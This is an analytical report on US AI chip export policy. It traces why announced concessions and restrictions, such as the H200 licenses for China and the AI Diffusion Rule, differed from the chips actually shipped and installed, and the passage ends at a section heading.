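# Announced and Actual AI Chip Export Policy: Why They Differ and How to Weigh the Evidence

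## What has to happen between an announcement and a chip in use?

Governments, above all the US government, decide which foreign buyers may obtain the chips that train and run AI systems. The public usually learns of these decisions when a president, minister or agency announces that a restriction is coming or that an existing one will be relaxed. The chips later shipped often do not match the announcement. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that a committee of the US House of Representatives released license records in November 2026 that list more than 879,000 AI chips as approved for China. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". A license is one of about ten steps between an announcement and a working chip, and different people control each step.

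### AI chips and how to count them

An AI chip, or accelerator, performs a very large number of simple arithmetic operations at the same time. Training an AI model and running it for users both consist mostly of such operations, so companies install the chips by the thousand in data centers. Nvidia, an American company, supplies most of the world's AI computing power. The American company AMD sells competing chips, Google and Amazon have designed their own, and Huawei is the leading Chinese maker.

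Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most advanced of these chips, especially to China. It argues that their computing power could serve Chinese military and intelligence purposes and that the United States should keep its technological lead. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some people think sales keep Chinese firms reliant on American suppliers and controls push China to build its own industry, while others reply that sales fill gaps that Chinese chipmakers cannot yet fill. The Trump administration has acted on both views. In April 2025 it blocked the H20 and the MI308, which Nvidia and AMD had designed for the Chinese market, and later that year it negotiated terms for their sale.

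Chips differ a great deal in speed, so a bare count of them reveals little. Researchers therefore convert different models into H100-equivalents (H100e), after Nvidia's H100. The research group Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second by the figure for the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

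Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei supplied about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, which equal only about 530,000 H100e.

The H100e unit measures peak arithmetic speed but not memory or the links between chips, both of which affect how fast a finished model can answer its users. Nvidia's H200, the main chip in the House records, has more and faster memory than the H100 but counts as one H100e because its peak speed is the same. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for running finished models that takes memory and communication between chips into account.

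### The agency and its instruments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes the Act as the permanent statutory basis for the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. Under the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, the president relies on the secretaries of Defense, State and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, as well as on Commerce. The Act lets BIS bring a rule into force quickly, without first publishing a draft and inviting comments.

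Most US chip controls are license requirements, so their effect depends heavily on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to grant. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its merits. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The change gave no company a right to export, but it improved the odds for applications that met a list of conditions.

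BIS can also restrict sales to particular buyers through its Entity List, which names foreign companies and other bodies to which exporters may not send specified goods without a license. Listed companies can still receive those goods under license, so the term "blacklist", which politicians and journalists often use, overstates the list's effect. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Shares Updated Data on Tech Transferred to Blacklisted Chinese Companies* reports that BIS approved licenses worth more than $23 billion for such companies.

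A third instrument is a letter from BIS, which can tell a single company that a given product now needs a license without issuing a public rule. Outsiders then depend on the company or the press to learn of the restriction. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a June 2026 case that involved AI models, not chips. The Commerce Department directed the developer Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

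### The chain of steps

The table below gives the usual order for a US concession, meaning a measure that permits exports which the government restricted before.

| Step | Who decides | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | President, minister or agency head | Speech, social media post or press release |
| Legal text | BIS | Rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, or an unpublished letter |
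| License application | The exporter | Confidential file at BIS |
| Approval | BIS, with Defense, State and Energy | Confidential license that states quantity and value |
| Acceptance of conditions | Exporter and buyer | Written acknowledgments in the exporter's files |
| Import permission | The buyer's government | Customs notice, or only press reports |
| Order and manufacture | Buyer, chip company and contract manufacturer | Purchase orders; inventory and revenue in company accounts |
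| Dispatch | The exporter | Test results, export filing and shipping papers |
| Arrival | Customs in the destination country | Import record |
| Installation | The data center's operator | Building work and cooling equipment in satellite images; company statements |

An export control needs fewer steps. Once the legal text or letter is in force, only enforcement remains, and the evidence of success is that chips do not turn up.

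The H200 concession shows how much can change between a statement and its legal text. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the chip and that the United States would receive 25 percent of the revenue. The rule took effect 38 days later, on 15 January 2026, with conditions that go well beyond the statement. An exporter's total shipments to China may not exceed half of its shipments of the same product to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. Exports to China from any other country remain under a presumption of denial. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that chips made abroad would presumably have to enter the United States for testing and incur a new 25 percent import duty. This duty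 appears to be the legal form that the announced revenue share took.

Companies sometimes act before the legal text is issued. On 19 December 2025, almost four weeks before the rule, Nvidia applied to export H200s to the Chinese internet company Tencent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets out the timetable that applies once BIS has registered an application. BIS has nine days to check the file and, where needed, refer it to other departments. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats a failure to answer as no objection. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that still objects can appeal to a higher committee, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the president.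 The process is supposed to end, or reach the president, within 90 days. But the clock stops while the applicant negotiates over conditions, while US officials check the buyer abroad, and while the US government waits for assurances from a foreign government. An application can therefore take much longer than 90 days without anyone breaking the timetable, and any shortage of staff at BIS could add to the delay.

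An approved license permits a shipment but does not require anyone to make it. It covers the named parties, goods and end use up to a fixed quantity and value, and generally lasts four years. BIS can suspend or revoke it without notice, and can order a shipment already under way to turn back. Outsiders rarely see these details because license files are confidential. The November 2026 records became public only because Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the 2018 Act to release them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026).

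The exporter must then give the buyer the license conditions in writing and, if the license requires it, get the buyer's written acknowledgment. Under the H200 conditions, a Chinese cloud company must screen its customers so that no prohibited party uses the chips remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a description of the buyer's physical security and a list of remote users in China, Russia and several other countries. A buyer that does not want the US government to have this information can abandon the purchase, and there will be no public record of why.

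The buyer's government can also block the import. In January 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told several companies that they would not approve H200 imports except in cases such as university research. Covington warned its clients at the time that Chinese regulators might block many of the exports that U.S. regulators had licensed.

Buyers then have to order the chips and factories have to make them, and either step can go wrong for ordinary commercial reasons. By early 2025 Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Nvidia's newest server racks. Epoch AI recounts that the buyers canceled or delayed at least some of those orders because the racks overheated. No export control was involved. An analyst who sees a shortfall in deliveries to China or the Gulf should consider such causes before blaming policy.

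An export filing is made when a shipment leaves, and the destination country records an import when it arrives, but the two records do not always agree. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia of servers, the machines that house AI chips, in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Company accounts don't necessarily show when chips reach the company that will use them, because a chip company books revenue when it delivers the hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers.

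For policy purposes, delivery means that the chips have arrived where the named buyer is allowed to use them. Installing them can take weeks or months more. Outsiders can track installation at very large sites with satellite images. You et al. combined such images with Amazon's statements to estimate that one campus in Indiana would have about a million of Amazon's own chips running by January 2026.

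### Four kinds of gap

An implementation gap is a difference between what a government announced and what it enacted, enforced or allowed to arrive. It takes four forms, each requiring different evidence.

- Announced but not enacted: for 38 days after Trump's statement of 8 December 2025, no published rule stood behind the H200 concession.
- Enacted but not enforced: a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips was still in the regulations in January 2026, though the administration had announced in May 2025 that it would no longer enforce it.
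- Permitted but not delivered: eleven weeks after the H200 statement, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none to China, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported.
- Practiced but never announced: China's reported refusal of H200 imports reached companies privately, with no published order.

Someone who read only official statements would miss the last of these gaps and, in the other three, would mistake what was announced for what happened. A single policy can also go through several gaps in turn, as the H200 policy did within three months.

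### Why the gap matters

Governments and researchers want to know who holds how much computing power because it limits what AI systems a company or country can build and run. Few owners publish the figure, so estimates rely on public information, especially announcements. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips that year. That would be about one in eight of those sold in 2024, but Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan. Epoch AI prefers to start from the revenue that chip companies report and uses such plans only as a check.

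Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power vary with what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about 14 percent of a world total of 20 million. The second estimate is higher largely because it includes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

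Each chip in the House records counts as one H100e or slightly more, so the approved chips come to nearly a third of ChinaTalk's central figure. An analyst who treated them as delivered would have raised the estimate of China's computing power by that much, although nothing had shipped under the licenses as of 11 May 2026, the date of the records.

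## Why did most of the Nvidia chips approved for China not arrive?

Most of the H200s that Nvidia sent toward China under US licenses seem to have stopped in Hong Kong, without crossing the customs border into the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from early November, reported about 600,000 chips there. By then, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. US conditions delayed the sales and limited their size, but the chips in Hong Kong had presumably already met those conditions. A year earlier, the US government had made a similar concession for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and almost no sales followed.

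### The H20 in 2025

Until April 2025 Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a license. That month the US government told the company it now needed one. According to Alpha Spread, which compiles figures from companies' results calls, Nvidia booked $4.6 billion of H20 revenue in the quarter to late April. Because of the new requirement, it could not ship a further $2.5 billion and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales the next quarter. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, a chapter of its annual report for the year to 25 January 2026, records a charge of $4.5 billion for surplus H20 chips and for supplies the company had promised to buy.

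The administration reversed course in July. Officials began reviewing applications for H20 licenses late that month and granted some within weeks, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of Nvidia's August results call. In early August the administration added a condition that the US government would receive 15 percent of the proceeds when Nvidia and AMD sold certain chips to approved Chinese buyers. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts on 27 August that officials had "expressed an expectation" of this payment but had published no regulation to require it. Fortune (2025) reported her remarks and Nvidia's view that nothing concrete had yet come of the plan. Nvidia warned in its quarterly filing that the arrangement could lead to litigation. A payment tied to export licenses could be challenged in court because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

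By the date of that call, Nvidia had shipped no H20s under the new licenses. It left them out of its forecast but thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the quarter to October if "geopolitical" issues eased. Actual sales were about $50 million, according to VectorShift, another publisher of call summaries. Kress said in November that large orders had never materialized, and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China. China's internet regulator had also summoned Nvidia on 31 July to answer questions about alleged security risks in the H20.

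In all, Nvidia earned about $60 million under the H20 licenses. That is 3 percent of the lowest amount it had thought possible for a single quarter, and little more than 1 percent of its sales in the last quarter before the license requirement took full effect. The April control worked at once, but the July concession hardly worked at all, because the US government could stop the trade by notifying one company but needed buyers to place orders to restart it.

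### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), with the rule that carried out President Trump's H200 concession of 8 December 2025. In the release, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, argued that controls should change as technology does and that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry.

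The text that the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 15 January defines the volume cap, the supply certification and the American test closely, and sets performance limits and rules on remote access as well:

- The chip must stay below two performance limits. Its "total processing performance" must be under 21,000, and data must move between the chip and its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the limit. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
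- The volume cap of one half is measured in processing performance, not in chips, and covers China and Macau together. The count of American sales runs from the chip's first commercial sale in the United States to the date of the application. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China.
- The supply certification covers American orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, new or existing, and not only for the H200. The exporter must also certify that making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
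- The laboratory that tests each shipment may choose a sample and need not check every chip. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. BIS can drop a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and an exporter that relied on it then loses case-by-case review until it names a replacement.
- The exporter must certify that no military or intelligence user will receive the chips or gain remote access to them. A Chinese cloud company, which must screen its customers for this purpose, may not pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips, meaning the numbers that make up the finished model, to anyone whom the license application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

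BIS still applies a presumption of denial to applications that include neither these certifications nor a commitment to supply them before export. It expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have some chance of approval.

The testing condition also means that licensed H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, must travel to the United States before going to China, so they incur the 25 percent import duty. The administration may have chosen an import duty because the Constitution bans taxes on exports.

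The rule eased review only for users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for its data center in Malaysia, for instance, still faced a presumption of denial. This mattered once the Chinese government began telling companies where they could keep their chips.

### From approval to arrival

In February 2026 the US government granted Nvidia a license to export small amounts of H200s to named Chinese customers. When Nvidia published its annual report, it had earned nothing under the license, and it wrote that it did not know whether China would allow any imports.

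AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), also a Reuters story, reports that by May the Commerce Department had expanded its approvals to around ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered any chips to them. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported on 21 May that the Chinese government had still not formally approved H200 imports.

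According to license records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China as of 11 May, and BIS had approved 879,868, about 26 percent. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, who thought that approving about one chip in four did not look like a rubber stamp. The unapproved share may overstate how much BIS held back, since an applicant can ask for more chips than it expects to sell and some applications may still have been under review.

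News reports often treated the 879,868 chips as Nvidia's, but the total includes AMD's. The buyers that EconoTimes lists account for 572,000 chips. Nvidia had approval to sell 272,000 of these, with 75,000 each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. AMD had approval to sell the other 300,000, with 75,000 each for a ByteDance subsidiary, a Tencent subsidiary, the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video company Kuaishou. EconoTimes does not name buyers for the remaining 308,000 or so chips, and any number of them could be Nvidia's. Nvidia's approvals in May therefore covered between 272,000 and about 580,000 chips.

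Shipments had begun by mid-July. On 14 July, seven months after the president's announcement, Kessler told the House committee that "very few" H200s had gone to China. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported that he meant the mainland and Hong Kong together. BIS had meanwhile kept approving buyers, including a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE.

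In August the Financial Times reported the first sizeable deliveries of H200s to mainland China, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. According to Reuters' summary, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips in recent weeks, and a few other firms expected similar batches. The Financial Times gave the American allowance as up to 100,000 H200s per company, compared with 75,000 in the May records. BIS may have raised the allowance in the meantime, or the newspaper's sources may have rounded up. Depending on which figure is used, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10 or 13 percent of what they were allowed to buy.

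Nvidia's own figures suggest that its licensed chip sales to China started slowly and then jumped. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, Kress reported that H200s for customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of data center revenue in the quarter to 26 July. That revenue was $89 billion, so the H200s brought in less than $890 million. In the next quarter, to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported, although the company had left such sales out of its forecast. Those sales were about 2 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue for that quarter, which was $107.6 billion according to results it published on 17 November.

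On the same day, Kress, by then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of this generation to China and had again left them out of its forecast. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

The table follows the H200 and similar chips along the chain.

| Step | Quantity | Date of the evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | None given | 8 December 2025 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
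| Legal text | At most half of the exporter's US sales of the same chip | 15 January 2026 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Applications | 3.4 million chips, Nvidia and AMD | 11 May 2026 | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| US approval | 879,868 chips, of which 272,000 to 580,000 from Nvidia | 11 May 2026 | Inquisitr; EconoTimes |
| Chinese import permission | Possibly fewer than 200,000 H200s | July 2026 | AsiaOne |
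| Dispatch as far as Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s in storage | 6 November 2026 | AsiaOne |
| Arrival on the mainland | About 10,000 H200s for each of several companies | 6 November 2026 | AsiaOne |
| Further shipments | None planned | 17 November 2026 | Reuters |

The number of chips fell sharply at two steps, US approval and the mainland border. Of the chips requested, 74 percent did not get US approval. No loss is visible between approval and Hong Kong, since the reported stock is slightly larger than the most that Nvidia can have had approved in May, and BIS approved more buyers after that. The steepest fall was at the mainland border. Even if ten companies had received 10,000 chips each, a generous reading of "several", the mainland would have had 100,000 H200s, or one in seven of those that had reached at least Hong Kong.

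The 600,000 figure is the weakest in the table. It comes from two unnamed people and implies more sales than Nvidia has reported. If, as Kessler testified, shipments to the mainland and Hong Kong together were still trivial in mid-July, nearly all of the stock must have arrived within four months. But even a stock of 200,000 would be at least twice the most that the mainland seems to have received through official channels, so the drop at the border does not depend on the exact figure.

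### How China restricts imports

No Chinese ministry has published a rule against the H200. Outsiders' information comes from companies and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and the guidance they describe has changed several times.

By July 2026, officials had relaxed the near-total refusal that companies met in January. According to a report by the technology publication The Information, recounted in the November AsiaOne story, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, the AI developer DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of the chips for training AI models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. For inference, which means running finished models for users, officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first.

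The split between training and inference follows from what Chinese chips can do. They do not yet match some of the H200's abilities, especially when it is combined with Nvidia's software, and these abilities matter most in training. Chinese chips are closer to good enough for inference, which will be a large and steady market. By reserving that market for domestic suppliers, the Chinese government can help them grow without holding back the companies that train models.

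The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese regulators also wanted companies to keep the H200s outside the mainland, to support domestic chipmakers, and had told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which is a separate customs territory. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) likewise reported that most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside the mainland and that the authorities licensed imports case by case.

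Under this guidance, the Chinese government wanted the chips outside the mainland, but BIS still presumed denial for Chinese companies that wanted them outside China. Only Hong Kong and Macau meet both requirements. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, and the January rule names Macau alongside China, yet both lie outside the mainland's customs border. These requirements would explain why chips collected in Hong Kong rather than in Singapore or Malaysia, where Chinese companies also use data centers.

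Most of the chips in Hong Kong seem to have been idle, since the people who spoke to Reuters described them as stored and awaiting shipment. If a licensed buyer installed them in a Hong Kong data center and its engineers in Beijing used them over a network, the chips would in some sense have arrived, because the buyer would have most of the benefit of an import. Power is an obstacle to doing this with all of them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would need about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling. That is as much as a very large data center campus uses, and one takes years to build.

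According to every account, the Chinese government imposed the restrictions because it wants to reduce its dependence on American technology and wants Chinese chipmakers to have customers. It had grounds to worry about dependence, since the US government cut off H20 sales without warning in April 2025 and allowed them again in July on new terms. Because the Chinese guidance is unpublished, officials can also loosen it for one company and tighten it for another without ever having to withdraw a rule in public.

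The evidence for all these details is secondhand. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission, which would be expected to manage such imports, did not answer Reuters' questions. But three news organizations with different sources describe the same policy, and Nvidia was uncertain in its annual report about whether China would allow imports, which fits their accounts. The evidence that the restriction exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the figure of 200,000 or the exact terms on location.

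### Other explanations

American conditions account for part of the shortfall. Nvidia spokesperson John Rizzo told CNBC that licensing had taken "more than half a year" and that approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, according to Inquisitr. These conditions explain why no chips could have arrived before February, and probably why so few had arrived by July. They also made each sale less attractive. Kress told analysts in August that the H200 shipments lowered Nvidia's profit margin, which suggests that Nvidia was paying at least part of the 25 percent duty and the cost of testing.

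The American conditions do not easily explain the stock in Hong Kong. A chip that reached Hong Kong with a license had already passed the laboratory inspection, and its importer had already paid the duty. If these conditions were the main obstacle, the H20 should also have sold better than the H200, because Nvidia's annual report describes the inspection and the 25 percent duty only for the H200. Yet H20 sales under license were $60 million, compared with at least $2.4 billion for the H200.

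That comparison is flawed because the H20 was also a much worse chip. Chinese buyers had good commercial reasons to refuse it, and Kress mentioned stronger Chinese competition when she explained the missing orders. Buyers' own doubts may therefore have played a large part in the H20's failure. They may also have worried that the US government would change its mind again, or disliked buying a chip that a Chinese regulator had publicly questioned. Nvidia's results don't show whether buyers held back for these reasons or because of government pressure, since a missing order looks the same in either case.

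The evidence for the H200 is better, and it shows strong demand. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one Reuters source. Prices would not have tripled if Chinese companies had lost interest in the chip. Small quantities also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, so some buyers were willing to pay extra and take legal risks to get H200s.

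The price is incomplete evidence of demand, however, because buyers on the unofficial market avoid customer screening and don't have to give the US government lists of remote users or descriptions of a building's security. A company could want the H200 badly and still refuse to buy it with those requirements. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful card that complies with the export rules, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. The companies may have preferred Nvidia hardware without special conditions, but the orders are equally consistent with the Chinese government objecting less to weaker chips. Only the companies know how many H200 purchases they gave up because of the American terms, and none has explained its decision publicly.

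Supply constraints and weak incentives may also have limited how many H200s Nvidia was willing to make. Nvidia could not make enough chips for its customers in 2026 and expected the shortage to last at least until early 2028. The January rule barred it from letting Chinese sales delay American orders, and the H200's lower margins gave it little commercial reason to put China first. But these factors cannot explain why finished chips did not cross the border.

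### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

The halt of November 2026 came just after Nvidia's best quarter for licensed sales. The simplest explanation is that enough chips were already in Hong Kong. If the mainland admitted about 10,000 chips per company over several months, the stock in Hong Kong would last for years, and Nvidia's customers would have no reason to order more. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told CNBC that sales had stayed limited because the Chinese government had not authorized imports.

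Politics in Washington had also turned against Nvidia. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for the H200 concession, resigned as chief executive the week before the halt became public. On 16 November, the day before Kress's announcement, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies using Nvidia chips in data centers in third countries. Two days after the announcement, the House committee published the license records. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said Nvidia's applications named two companies he suspected of being fronts for smugglers, and that he would be very concerned if BIS had approved sales to them.

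The Chinese import restrictions are the better explanation, because they were in place throughout 2026, while American pressure peaked only in November. But they do not explain the timing, because Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion worth of chips between late July and late October even though the mainland had admitted few all year. Something changed in the following weeks, and a company that wanted to avoid further trouble in Congress would have had a reason to stop in November regardless of what the Chinese government did. Nvidia told the Washington Examiner that its limited shipments were legal and that BIS had authorized them.

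## Which announced restrictions never took effect, or took effect late?

The H200 concession stalled largely because a foreign government had to agree to the imports. The US government can impose restrictions alone, but BIS has still dropped, suspended or delayed several of them. It never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and it suspended the Affiliates Rule of September 2025 after about six weeks. Its controls on chips for Southeast Asia and on remote access to data centers took effect in November 2026, about 16 months after the press first described a draft.

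### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Until then, BIS had required licenses for advanced chips mainly when they went to China and other countries it regarded as security risks. The new rule extended the requirement worldwide, with terms that depended on the tier BIS assigned to each country. It also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of some advanced models.

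The rule formally took effect on 13 January, the day BIS issued it. But Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) notes that companies did not have to comply until 15 May, so the incoming Trump administration had nearly four months to decide whether to keep it.

On 13 May, two days before the deadline and amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule. According to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the agency promised to publish a formal rescission in the Federal Register and, later, a replacement. Meanwhile, it told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, including its license requirements.

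Only the instruction to officials took effect immediately. BIS published no rescission for the next 18 months, so the regulations still required a license to export advanced chips to almost any country. An exporter who shipped without one was relying on an announcement. Unlike the H200 sales to China, these shipments could go ahead at once because they required no action from officials.

By July 2026, BIS no longer seemed to want to replace the rule. AsiaOne reported that BIS head Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee the rule was not "worth replacing", although he expected further regulation of chips and AI.

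BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a longer document on a different subject, where it wrote that the rule "has never been enforced". The agency removed the worldwide license requirement, the control on model weights and several license exceptions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists two provisions that remain, a license exception for advanced chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a provision that applies US controls to chips made abroad with American technology.

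### Did Chinese-owned firms abroad need a license?

The unfinished rescission caused most trouble over a narrow question. Suppose that a Chinese internet company had a subsidiary in Malaysia, and the subsidiary wanted Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200. Before the Diffusion Rule, the US government did not require licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia as such, so everything turned on who owned the buyer. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) sets out how the relevant requirement moved through the regulations:

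1. On 17 November 2023, BIS introduced a license requirement for advanced chips sold to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. It applied wherever the company itself was located. The regulations call the embargoed countries Country Group D:5, which has more than 20 members, including China. BIS put the requirement in section 744.23, which restricts particular users.
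2. In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the more powerful class of chips, which includes Blackwell, into section 742.6. There it became part of the new worldwide license requirement. The requirement for the less powerful class stayed where it was.
3. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

From then on, the only text requiring a license for the Malaysian subsidiary's Blackwell chips was in a section that BIS had said it would not enforce. A company could read the announcement as suspending the whole worldwide requirement, including the older rule about Chinese parents that BIS had merged into it, or as suspending only what the Diffusion Rule had added.

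The announcement did not make clear whether BIS would still enforce older requirements that the Diffusion Rule had absorbed. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, BIS told officials not to enforce the rule or its license and compliance requirements, with no exception for the older ones. A year later, BIS described the announcement as covering the rule's "new compliance requirements". The agency's argument depends on the word "new", because the requirement about Chinese parent companies dated from 2023.

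A better argument for the agency is that the lenient reading leads to a result BIS can hardly have intended. The license requirement for weaker chips had stayed in section 744.23, so the Malaysian subsidiary would have needed a license for those chips but not for Blackwell. Still, exporters had to work out the agency's intention for themselves, and some stood to profit from the lenient reading.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that compliance staff at distributors and assemblers began asking whether the older controls had lapsed too. Chinese companies had set up subsidiaries in Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and elsewhere, and some of these obtained advanced chips on the assumption that no license was needed. The article puts the gap at about 18 months, but only about twelve and a half months passed between the May 2025 announcement and the May 2026 guidance.

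On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington, alleging that Chinese companies now faced no effective restrictions on buying the most advanced chips abroad. Two days later, BIS issued its guidance, which said that the agency had received questions about whether it still enforced the 2023 requirement, and that it did. A license was required for every destination outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The promise not to enforce covered only other buyers.

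BIS ended the guidance by reassuring "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise complied with the regulations that they did not have to stop using, storing or servicing their chips "until further notice". It also referred companies to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations.

Officials spent the following week arguing over whether there had been a gap. The agency's official position was that the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023, but some in the administration privately doubted this, according to Tech Times, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Officials also disagreed about whether companies had used any gap to send Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

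Members of Congress objected mainly to the reassurance. At the hearing on 14 July, Bill Huizenga, a Republican, asked Kessler why Chinese companies could keep Blackwell chips "that they may have gotten through either smuggling or other loopholes". Kessler replied that companies without a license should report the violation themselves. Huizenga called the answer unacceptable and wanted BIS to say plainly that the companies could not keep the chips.

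This disagreement was partly about the word "gap". BIS has the better legal case, since the license requirement stayed in the regulations throughout. But the requirement also covered many ordinary sales that BIS had decided to ignore, so exporters could not tell from the text alone which sales the agency would tolerate. In practice there was a gap, at least for companies that chose the lenient reading.

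Who was at fault also depended on whether there had been a legal gap. If there had, the sellers had done nothing wrong, and the administration had accidentally let Chinese companies buy chips better than the H200. If there hadn't, the sales were violations that BIS had failed to prevent for a year.

Huizenga read the guidance somewhat too broadly. The reassurance covered only operators who otherwise followed the regulations, so a company that had knowingly smuggled chips would not qualify. It could, however, cover a Malaysian data center that had innocently installed chips for a Chinese subsidiary. He was right that the guidance did nothing about chips already in place, since it did not order anyone to return them or switch them off.

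An unlicensed Blackwell sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia is diversion under BIS's reading but a legal export under the lenient one. Because of this dispute, two analysts with identical shipping records could report very different amounts of smuggling.

### The Affiliates Rule

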